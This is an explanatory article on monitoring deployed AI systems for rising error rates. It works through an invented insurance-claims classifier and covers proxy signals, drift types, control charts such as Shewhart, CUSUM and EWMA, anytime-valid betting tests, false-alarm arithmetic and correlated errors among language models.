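# Abnormal outputs as early warning signals in AI monitoring: error clusters, confidence shifts and human overrides

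## What can be observed before errors are confirmed

AI monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves once people rely on it for real work. Developers test a system before release, but under controlled conditions, and the cases it receives keep changing afterwards. One task of monitoring is to notice early when the system starts making more mistakes than it used to. Abnormal outputs can be a sign of this, such as errors that cluster in one place, confidence scores that fall or rise, or an answer that the system almost never gives. Another possible sign is that people overrule the system's decisions or complain about them. Engineers use this indirect evidence because the error rate, which would show the problem directly, tends to be known only after the damage is done.

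*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, defines post-deployment monitoring broadly as any measurement, continuous or occasional, of a system in at least partial working operation. The report sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure), human factors (how people and the system interact, and whether the outputs are good and transparent), security, compliance with laws and rules, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing. Error clusters, confidence scores and odd outputs fall mostly under functionality, while overrides and complaints fall mostly under human factors.

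Rao and colleagues conclude from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 that experts agree monitoring is needed, but that validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected them. Other surveys support the general conclusion. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) identifies 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after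 deployment.

### Why the error rate is usually unknown

To confirm that an output was wrong, someone needs the correct answer for that case, called the label. The time between an output and the arrival of its label is the label delay. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval a "blind period" and says it lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

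Errors take a long time to confirm even in payment fraud, one of the quicker fields. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the payments company Ant International for transactions made in April and May 2026. Of the reports of fraud and chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) that had reached the company by 26 October, 65.5% came within 30 days of the transaction, 85.7% within 60 and 93.9% within 90. It took 135 days to collect 99% of them. These figures slightly understate the delay because they leave out any reports still to come. A fraudulent transaction looks the same as a legitimate one until a report arrives, so a team that counts its missed fraud after a month will see only about two thirds of what eventually comes to light, and may think it is catching more fraud than it is.

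Sometimes labels arrive for only a few cases, and those cases are not a random sample. Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, fewer than 1%, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. The data cover denials in general, whether or not software was involved. The share overturned on appeal can't be applied to all 85 million denials, because people who appeal may have stronger cases or more stamina than people who give up, and the insurers are judging their own decisions. Appeals against denials also provide no information about claims that the insurers paid but should have refused.

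Other labels never come, because the decision itself prevents them. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that an evaluation restricted to accepted cases can be biased. Corrective action has a similar effect, as Naveed and colleagues note. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff intervene in time to keep the patient well, the prediction counts as an error even if the patient would have deteriorated without their help.

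### An invented claims system

An imaginary insurer uses an AI system to classify 2,000 claims a day as "pay", "refuse" or "ask for more documents". The insurer divides this traffic into 200 segments of 10 claims each. A segment is a part of the traffic that shares a feature, such as a site, user group, input type or server; here it is one type of claim at one office. When working normally, the system misclassifies 2% of claims, which is about 40 errors a day, or an average of one error per segment every five days. A clerk sees each classification and can override it by rejecting, reversing or replacing it.

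If a software update doubles the error rate to 4% and labels take 60 days to arrive, the insurer makes 40 extra mistakes a day. It will have made 2,400 extra mistakes by the time it receives the first label for a decision made after the update.

The insurer could pay someone to check a sample of claims by hand, and having some labels is much better than having none. But expert labels are expensive, and Dolin and colleagues list cost as an obstacle, alongside labels that arrive late or not at all. An auditor who checks 20 random claims a day would expect to find about three errors a week at the healthy rate and between five and six at the doubled rate. With counts that small, the weekly totals from a healthy system and a broken one can easily look alike.

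A fault confined to one segment is even harder to see in the totals. Suppose the scanner at one office starts dropping the second page of every form, and all 10 claims in one segment come out wrong. The daily error count rises from about 40 to about 50, and the overall error rate from 2% to 2.5%, although the error rate in that segment is 100%. Dolin and colleagues likewise note that average performance can mask a decline in a particular subgroup of patients.

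Without labels, the insurer has to rely on proxy signals, which are measurements that are available immediately and expected to change when the error rate changes, such as the share of claims that clerks override. To recognise a change, the insurer also needs a baseline, meaning the level and spread of the measurement while the system was working properly. Naveed and colleagues mention several possible baselines, including the training data, a reference dataset and a validated past period, and they point out that the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines. If the insurer takes its baseline from the month after the faulty update, it will treat the faulty behaviour as normal. Participants in the NIST workshops still saw gaps in current practice in how to set baselines and how to decide which deviations should trigger a review. Control charts are one established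 way to derive limits for triggering a review from a baseline.

### Three kinds of drift

Software can break suddenly, as the scanner did. A system's performance can also decline with no defect in the code, because the world no longer matches its training data. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, P(X), in how often each answer is correct, P(Y), or in the probability of each answer being correct given the input, P(Y|X). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) illustrates all three with examples from diagnosis.

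With *changed inputs* (covariate shift), a model trained on elderly patients might begin to receive data from younger ones. The same findings still indicate the same disease, so P(Y|X) is unchanged, but the model was trained on little data from younger patients and may or may not be accurate for them.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each correct answer occurs, as when an outbreak makes a disease much more common without changing how sick patients look. It can change a model's overall accuracy even if the model has become no worse at recognising either sick or healthy patients. Suppose a model catches 90% of the sick and correctly clears 99% of the healthy. If 5% of patients are sick, it errs on 1.45% of all cases (0.05 × 10% plus 0.95 × 1%). If 20% are sick, it errs on 2.8%, nearly double. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend tracking the model's accuracy on each group separately,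 since a change in frequency alone affects neither figure.

In *concept drift*, the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, when new clinical guidelines assign a different diagnosis to the same findings, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong, even though the patients look no different.

Real episodes often mix these, and the vocabulary is unsettled, as NIST complains. For example, most authors use "label shift" for changes in the correct answers, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review from the same research group (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), uses "label drift" for changes in the model's own predictions. Only the predictions can be observed on the day they are made.

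Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, cannot be detected from the model alone if the mix of inputs stays the same. An unaltered model treats the same input in the same way, so the mix of outputs and the confidence scores also stay the same, however many of the outputs have become wrong. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 transactions by injecting artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxy signals detected the drift every time the inputs had changed, but never when only the relation between input and answer had changed.

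*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulated mental-health classifier. Statistical comparisons of 22 input features produced scattered alerts that were unrelated to the amount of drift, and some came before any drift had begun. A detector that used labels raised an alert soon after performance began to decline, provided the labels arrived instantly. When labels were delayed by months to years, as they are for real mental-health outcomes, it raised no alert before the simulation ended.

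Human reactions can reveal errors that statistics on the outputs cannot, because people may have information from outside the model. A clerk who has read the new policy rules may start to override decisions even though the system's outputs still look normal, and a customer who knows the terms may complain, though neither is certain to happen.

Drift without harm is the opposite problem, less dangerous but probably more tiresome. A storm may bring the insurer many roof claims that the system handles well. The mix of inputs and outputs then departs sharply from the baseline, and any rule based on that mix raises a false alarm, an alert while the system is working as it did at baseline. Naveed and colleagues therefore separate the property a team cares about from its proxy, since a shift in predictions is visible without labels but does not by itself establish that performance has fallen.

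### The signals side by side

The table compares the main signals with the confirmed error rate, using the imaginary insurer as an example. The times are rough and would differ in other fields.

| Signal | What is counted | Who or what produces it | How soon | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error rate | Outputs that disagree with the label | Audits, appeals, final outcomes | Weeks to years | Yes |
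| Clustered errors | Errors that share a segment or fall close together in time | The same sources; clerks' corrections can stand in | As soon as errors are confirmed or suspected | Yes, or a substitute |
| Confidence shifts | Average score; share of very low or very high scores | The system | At once | No, though checking the scores against accuracy does |
| Unexpected outputs | Share of each category; outputs that are rare or break a rule | The system, with automatic checks | At once | No |
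| Overrides | Share of outputs that staff reject, reverse or replace | Clerks | Minutes to days | No |
| Complaints | Complaints per thousand claims, by subject and segment | Customers | Days to months | No |

Faster signals tend to be less informative. Confidence scores are immediate and easy to collect, but they come from the model whose reliability is in question. An override takes longer but records a person's judgement of the right answer, so it is something like a provisional label, subject to that person's errors. Complaints come from people who may know facts unavailable to both the system and the clerk, but most people never complain. One participant in the NIST workshops expected automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, to go unanswered or to draw answers only from unhappy people.

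### Abnormal and wrong are different things

An output is abnormal if it departs from the baseline, and wrong if it disagrees with the label. Suppose a system that nearly always pays burst-pipe claims refuses one because the policy lapsed the day before. That output is abnormal but correct. If the system then pays a windscreen claim that another insurer has already settled, the output is wrong even though it looks like thousands of others.

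Research on image classifiers treats detecting inputs unlike the training data and predicting which outputs are wrong as separate problems, and progress on one need not help with the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same network in two ways on a standard set of everyday images. The version trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, was better at detecting images unlike its training data, in this case handwritten digits, but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on everyday images. A team that chose between the two versions by the first test alone would have picked the one whose confidence scores were less useful for finding errors.

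Even whether an input is unusual is hard to measure directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors of unusual inputs actually measure whether the input produces an atypical internal representation or an unconfident prediction. An input can therefore pass as ordinary if the model has never learned the features that make it unusual. Guan and colleagues give a clinical example, in which one extreme laboratory value or unreadable image can lead to a confident but wrong prediction.

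A single odd refusal therefore gives the insurer a reason to review that one file. Evidence about the system as a whole has to come from a change in how often odd refusals occur, and their number varies from day to day even when the system is working properly.

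## Ordinary variation and real change

When healthy, the invented claims system averages 40 errors a day, but few days have exactly 40. Suppose the insurer could count the errors each evening. (In practice it would chart something it can count immediately, such as overrides, but the arithmetic is the same for any daily count.) If Tuesday's count is 52, which is 30% above average, the insurer needs to know how often a healthy system produces a count that high before looking for a fault.

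If each of n claims has the same probability p of being misclassified, and errors are independent, the daily error count has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For 2,000 claims and p = 0.02, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is √39.2, or about 6.3. Tuesday's count of 52 is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable because a healthy system makes 52 or more errors on 3.7% of days, or about once a month.

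Guan and colleagues define degradation as a performance measure falling more than a set margin below its value on validation data, but they don't specify how wide the margin should be. The number of claims matters as much as the size of the rise in errors. If the error rate is normally 2%, its standard deviation on 2,000 claims is 0.31 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would be very unusual in a healthy system. On 200 claims, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

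### The Shewhart chart

The simplest control chart takes its name from Walter Shewhart, an engineer who developed it in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The insurer estimates the mean and standard deviation from its baseline, draws a limit three standard deviations to either side of the mean, and raises an alert on any day when the count falls outside:

limits = np ± 3√(np(1 − p)) = 40 ± 18.8, or about 21 and 59

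The lower limit is also useful, because a sudden drop in recorded errors may mean either that the system has improved or that the recording has failed.

The run length is the number of periods before a rule raises an alert. For a Shewhart chart, the average run length is 1 divided by the probability that a single day falls outside the limits. A normally distributed measurement falls outside them on 0.27% of healthy days, so false alarms are 370 days apart on average. The insurer's counts are whole numbers and slightly skewed, so an exact calculation gives 0.33%, or one false alarm in about 300 days. Even at that rate, the insurer has a one in ten chance of a false alarm within the first month or so.

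The chart detects large faults quickly. If an update doubles the error rate to 4%, the count exceeds the upper limit on the first day with a probability of about 99%. A smaller rise can go unnoticed for weeks. When the mean rises by one standard deviation, to about 46 errors a day, the upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new mean. A normally distributed measurement exceeds that limit on 2.3% of days, so the first alert takes 44 days on average.

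### The CUSUM

The Shewhart chart is slow to reveal small faults because each point uses only the latest measurement or sample, even if the previous two days were also a little high. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total. Each point therefore uses all the measurements so far, as SAS's software manual page *XCHART Statement* explains.

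The insurer first converts each day's count x into a number of standard deviations from the mean, y = (x − 40)/6.3. It then updates the sum each evening:

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + y − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the insurer raises an alert when it exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards while the system is healthy, and the "max" stops it from going below zero, so that a long good spell can't offset a later fault. A mirror-image sum detects falls. Common choices are k = ½ and h = 5. Converted to error counts, these values mean that the insurer adds the day's count minus 43.1 to the sum, resets any negative total to zero, and raises an alert when the total exceeds 31.3.

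The invented counts below come from a system whose mean has risen to about 46.

| Day | Errors | Errors minus 43.1 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 41 | −2.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 52 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 45 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 6.9 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 39 | −4.1 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 51 | 7.9 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 47 | 3.9 | 27.2 |
| 9 | 44 | 0.9 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 49 | 5.9 | 34.0 |

The highest count is 52, well inside the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM raises an alert on day 10. The sum has been above zero for ten days, which suggests when the rise began. Dividing the final sum by ten and adding 43.1 gives a rough estimate of the new mean, 46.5 errors a day.

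The choice of k comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if there is a fault than if there is none. Maghsoodloo (2013) derives the chart from this ratio in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. For a normal measurement and a fault that raises the mean by δ standard deviations, the logarithm of one day's likelihood ratio is δ(y − δ/2). When δ = 1, this is y − ½, the amount the insurer adds to its sum each day. A day with 52 errors is about four times as probable after the one-deviation rise as before it, while a day with 40 errors is 0.6 times as probable. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the CUSUM combines the evidence from successive days.

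Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the general rule that k should be half the shift one wants to detect. Among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, this choice detects a shift of that size fastest. A small k suits small shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones.

A sum of 5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁵, or about 148, but even a healthy system will eventually reach that ratio by chance. This is because the reset to zero makes the sum start from whichever day gives the strongest evidence of a fault, and there are many possible starting days.

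### Speed against false alarms

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average run lengths for normally distributed measurements whose healthy mean and standard deviation are known exactly. It also covers the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a compromise between the two charts. The EWMA is a running average, z(today) = λx + (1 − λ)z(yesterday), that gives older days less weight. In the table below, the errors per day are the insurer's equivalents, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.4.

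| Rise in mean (standard deviations) | Errors per day | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = ½, h = 5) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alert is false) | 40 | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 46 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 53 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM takes about 10 days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, compared with about 44 for the Shewhart chart, and it also has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster once the rise reaches three standard deviations. According to the chapter, people often run both.

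The 44-day figure overstates the Shewhart chart's average wait on the insurer's data, because error counts vary more as their mean rises. An exact calculation for 2,000 claims gives about 26 days, while the CUSUM's wait stays close to 10 days. At six extra errors a day, the insurer would still make about 160 extra errors before the Shewhart alert and about 65 before the CUSUM alert. The broken scanner adds about 10 errors a day, which the Shewhart chart would take roughly 12 days to detect and the CUSUM roughly 5.

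Narrower limits make any chart detect changes sooner, but they also cause more false alarms. With normal measurements and limits at two standard deviations, a Shewhart chart would detect the one-deviation rise in about 6 days on average, but it would also raise a false alarm every 22 days. According to the chapter, adding rules to the chart, such as an alert after several consecutive days above the mean, also sharply reduces the time between false alarms.

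Faster detection is sometimes worth more frequent false alarms, but only for a while. If the insurer doubts that a repair worked, it could restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. According to the chapter, this head start cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 periods to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

### What breaks the simple limits

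All these figures assume that healthy days are alike, that errors are independent, and that the insurer knows the true baseline.

Suppose the insurer averages 2,000 claims a day but receives 3,000 on Mondays and 1,000 on Sundays. A healthy Monday then has 60 errors on average, so more than half of Mondays would trigger a false alarm. On a Sunday, the error rate could double and produce only 40 errors, which looks normal. Charting the error rate with limits that depend on the day's volume n, p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), solves this problem as long as the healthy rate p is the same every day. If Monday's claims are also harder, Mondays need their own baseline.

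The mix of cases can also change for longer periods. Suppose that 80% of claims are simple, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are complex, with a rate of 6%. The overall rate is then the usual 2%. If complex claims grow to 40%, the overall rate rises to 3%, or 60 errors a day, even though the system is as accurate as before on both kinds of claim. The insurer can allow for this by calculating an expected count from each day's mix and charting the difference between the actual and expected counts. But this adjustment can hide the 20 extra mistakes a day that still affect customers, and the insurer may want to send more of the complex claims to clerks.

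*Excess variation*, which statisticians call overdispersion, arises when errors are not independent. For example, if the system misreads a form from one garage, it may get every claim on that form wrong. Suppose errors always come in groups of four, with an average of 10 groups a day. The mean is still 40, but the standard deviation doubles to 12.6. The insurer's limits of 21 and 59 would then produce a false alarm about once a week. The insurer can correct this by calculating the standard deviation from the actual daily counts in the baseline instead of from the formula. The resulting limits of about 2 and 78 are accurate but too wide to be very useful, so charting the number of separate groups may work better.

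Successive days may also resemble each other, for instance when a backlog takes a week to clear. This is a particular problem for a CUSUM, which counts several high days in a row as accumulating evidence. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk, derives a false-alarm rate that allows for this dependence. It assumes that each healthy risk estimate depends on the previous one in a simple way and that the random part is normally distributed, but it recommends measuring the baseline distribution in each deployment instead of relying on those assumptions.

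Even a clean baseline gives only an estimate of the standard deviation. In the textbook chapter's simulation of the usual procedure, which uses 25 small samples, the estimate was too low half the time and more than 10% too low in one case out of ten. An estimate 10% too low moves three-deviation limits in to 2.7 true standard deviations, which for normally distributed data cuts the average time between false alarms from 370 days to 144. One correction widens the limits enough to make the intended average time between false alarms 90% certain. In the chapter's EWMA example, with 100 baseline observations, this raises the limit multiplier from 2.94 to 3.38, and the chart still detects a shift of one standard deviation at the ninth observation.

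A baseline that already contains the fault is harder to correct. If the scanner was broken for half of the baseline period, the insurer would calculate a mean of about 45 and limits of about 21 and 69. Days with the broken scanner, which average 50 errors, would almost never trigger an alert. If the scanner was broken for the whole period, the first alert might come when someone repairs it and the count falls.

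Plotting the baseline separately can reveal a fault that began or ended partway through. A constant fault looks like stability, and only labels for a sample of baseline cases can expose it. Updating the limits also risks mistaking a fault for normal behaviour. The monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) call for recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. Recalibrating is sensible when normal behaviour has changed, provided the insurer checks some labels before adopting the new limits.

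The measuring instrument may also change. Many companies use one large language model (LLM) to grade another's answers, and an update to the grader can look like a decline in the product. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. In 60 simulated runs in which a newer model version replaced the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause every time when it used 200 fixed answers. With 50 answers, re-scored less often, it detected the change in only 4 of the 60 runs. The insurer could similarly give clerks old claims with known answers from time to time, to see whether the clerks have become stricter.

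### Testing again every day

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a healthy system, but that figure applies to a single test on a sample whose size the tester fixed in advance. If someone runs the test every evening instead of using a control chart, and each test uses only that day's claims, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 healthy days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A Shewhart chart is also a daily test, but its designer chooses the limits with the run length in mind.

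Pooling all the data so far before each test slows this inflation but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations in which nothing changed. They used a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time, and it was when they calculated it once per sequence. When they recalculated it after every new observation, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

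Li found the same problem with a test that the paper describes as standard industry practice for monitoring an LLM grader. The test compares a recent window of scores with the baseline at the 5% significance level and repeats the comparison after every observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. In the streams where the grader did change, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs in the first dataset and 10 of 60 in the second. A team that counted these early alarms as successes would overestimate how quickly its monitor detects change.

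One could divide the permitted 10% among all the tests, giving each later test a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of doing this. Both control false alarms, but they treat the tests as largely unrelated, although each reuses nearly all of the previous test's data. The resulting bounds were looser than necessary, so a real fault would have taken longer to detect.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

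Some tests remain valid however often someone looks at them and whenever they decide to stop. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain them through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has, so the gambler can't expect to make money from a healthy system, whatever the strategy. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching that amount would expect to finish with more than the original unit, which fair bets don't allow. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the insurer raises an alert when the wealth reaches 20.

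For a crude example, suppose the gambler bets half their wealth each day, at even odds, that the count will be above 40. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. A healthy system has more than 40 errors on about 46% of days, so the bet is slightly unfavourable and the guarantee holds. If errors rise to 46 a day, the gambler wins on about four days in five. Their wealth then grows by a factor of about 2.5 every five days and passes 20 after about 16 days.

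This works well only if the fault is there from the start. On healthy days the same bets steadily lose money, and the gambler has to win back those losses before raising an alarm, so a healthy month would add about another month to the delay. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for an earlier, more refined method. When the average score rose by one standard deviation, the typical delay was 24 observations if the change came at the start and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations.

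The new method divides the initial unit of money among many gamblers, who hold cash until they start betting at different times. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the money. In the same test after 4,000 normal observations, the new method detected 90% of the changes within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

How much these delays matter depends on what counts as an observation. If the insurer monitors the score of each claim, 216 observations cover less than three hours of work, but if it monitors a daily total, they cover seven months.

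The guarantee is stronger than a control chart's. A CUSUM that averages 465 days between false alarms will eventually raise one, whereas *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this stronger guarantee, the delay in detecting a change must grow with the logarithm of the time before the change. A CUSUM avoids that growth because it allows occasional false alarms indefinitely. An insurer that can spend an afternoon on a false alarm once a year may well prefer the CUSUM, but the stronger guarantee is more attractive if every alarm shuts down a service.

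#### Conformal martingales

The gambler above knew how often a healthy count exceeds 40, but conformal martingales are betting tests for cases where nobody knows the healthy distribution. They turn each new measurement, such as a confidence score, into a rank among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, so the gambler bets that they will be uneven. The test needs no labels. *WATCH* (2025) uses a weighted version of these martingales to monitor deployed AI systems.

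In the standard version, new measurements join the pool used for ranking. After a change, the pool gradually fills with faulty cases, so later ones begin to look typical. Liu and colleagues therefore rank against a fixed reference set, and apply a small penalty to each of the gambler's bets because a finite set only approximates the healthy distribution. Later cases can't contaminate the fixed set, but like any baseline, it must have been healthy to begin with.

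Podkopaev and Ramdas raise the more basic objection that these tests detect change whether or not it does harm. In one simulation, how often each answer was the correct one drifted slowly. The martingales behaved much the same whether the drift barely affected accuracy or lowered it substantially, even though the researchers had given them labels and a score designed to reflect performance.

#### Testing for harm

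Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing for harm directly instead. A team chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and the largest increase it will tolerate. From labelled cases collected before release, it calculates a cautiously high estimate of the original error rate. As labels arrive during use, it keeps a cautiously low estimate of the current rate, which stays valid even when checked continually. It raises an alert only when the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than the tolerated increase.

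In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They treated an increase of up to 10 points in the error rate as tolerable. Only repositioning the digits, such as by shifting them, did consistent harm, although to a person this looked like the mildest distortion. A monitor that responded to visible changes in the images would have prioritized the wrong distortions.

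*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) extends the approach to faults that begin partway through use, and finds that the expected detection delay varies inversely with the increase in loss. The method needs labels, though they may come late and for only some cases. The insurer's labels take 60 days, so the method could confirm that a fault was harmful but could not give an early warning.

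### How many alarms are real

Even a well-designed monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose 2% of weeks contain a real fault, and the insurer's monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of fault-free weeks. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 weeks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a fault | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy weeks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
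| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. The 5% is the share of healthy weeks that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 49 times as many healthy weeks as faulty ones.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. An alarm is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as probable in a week with a fault as in a healthy week. Before the alarm, the probability of a fault was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, or a probability of 27%. That easily justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to switch the system off. After a week without an alarm, the probability of a fault is 2 in 933, or about 0.2%.

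The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 0.5% of weeks contained a fault, about 8% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms usually raises this share more than catching the last few faults does. Suppose the insurer raises its threshold so that the monitor catches only 70% of faults but fires in just 1% of healthy weeks. The likelihood ratio rises to 70 and the share of real alarms to 59%, but the insurer misses 6 of the 20 faults instead of 2.

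These calculations assume that the insurer knows how often its monitor is wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends setting tolerances for false positives and false negatives and recording how many of each occur. False alarms are fairly easy to record because staff investigate them and find nothing. To find missed faults, someone has to check weeks in which there was no alarm.

The figures are also for a single chart. Running one for each of the insurer's 200 segments would create many more chances for false alarms. If a second signal agreed with the first, the probability of a fault could be well above 27%, provided that the two don't tend to give false alarms at the same time.

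## Clustered errors

The insurer's daily count records how many errors occurred but not where. Forty errors spread over 40 segments and 40 errors in four segments produce the same point on a control chart, although in the second case every claim in those four segments had an error. A cluster is a set of errors in some period, segment or situation that is larger than expected if errors occurred independently at the baseline rate.

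A cluster in time is a burst, such as 30 errors in the hour after a database loses its connection. The broken scanner, which spoils every claim of one type at one office, produces a cluster in a segment. Errors can also share a cause without sharing a time or place. Suppose the system refuses claims for electric car batteries because it mistakes the battery for an accessory that the policy excludes. If eight of these claims arrive each day through eight different offices, the daily error count rises from 40 to 48 and no segment has more than one extra error. Neither increase looks unusual, and the pattern appears only when someone sorts the errors by type of car.

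### Why one mistake becomes many

Two similar errors are stronger evidence of a wider problem when they come from a model than when they come from two clerks. In a department of 50 clerks, one clerk's misunderstanding of a clause about water damage affects roughly a fiftieth of the water claims, and a colleague may notice the inconsistency. If a single model classifies every claim, the same misunderstanding affects all similar claims at all offices until someone changes the model. An LLM's answers vary somewhat between attempts, but every copy has the same tendencies.

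The insurer might hope that a second model from another company would catch the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both of the insurer's models misclassify 2% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of claims, or less than one a day. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 0.63% of claims, so the second model also misclassifies about 13 of the 40 claims the first model gets wrong each day.

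Measured correlations between language models' errors are high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models from different developers. Accurate models may agree more because they fail mainly on questions that have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

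Polling many models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the models are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have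 produced less than one such item. A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, who were themselves divided on many items. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. A shared tendency to answer "contradiction" seems to have mattered more, since the models wrongly gave that answer in half of the unanimous errors.

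The average correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk that every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

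Adding a second model from a different family gives limited protection against shared errors, and that model's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

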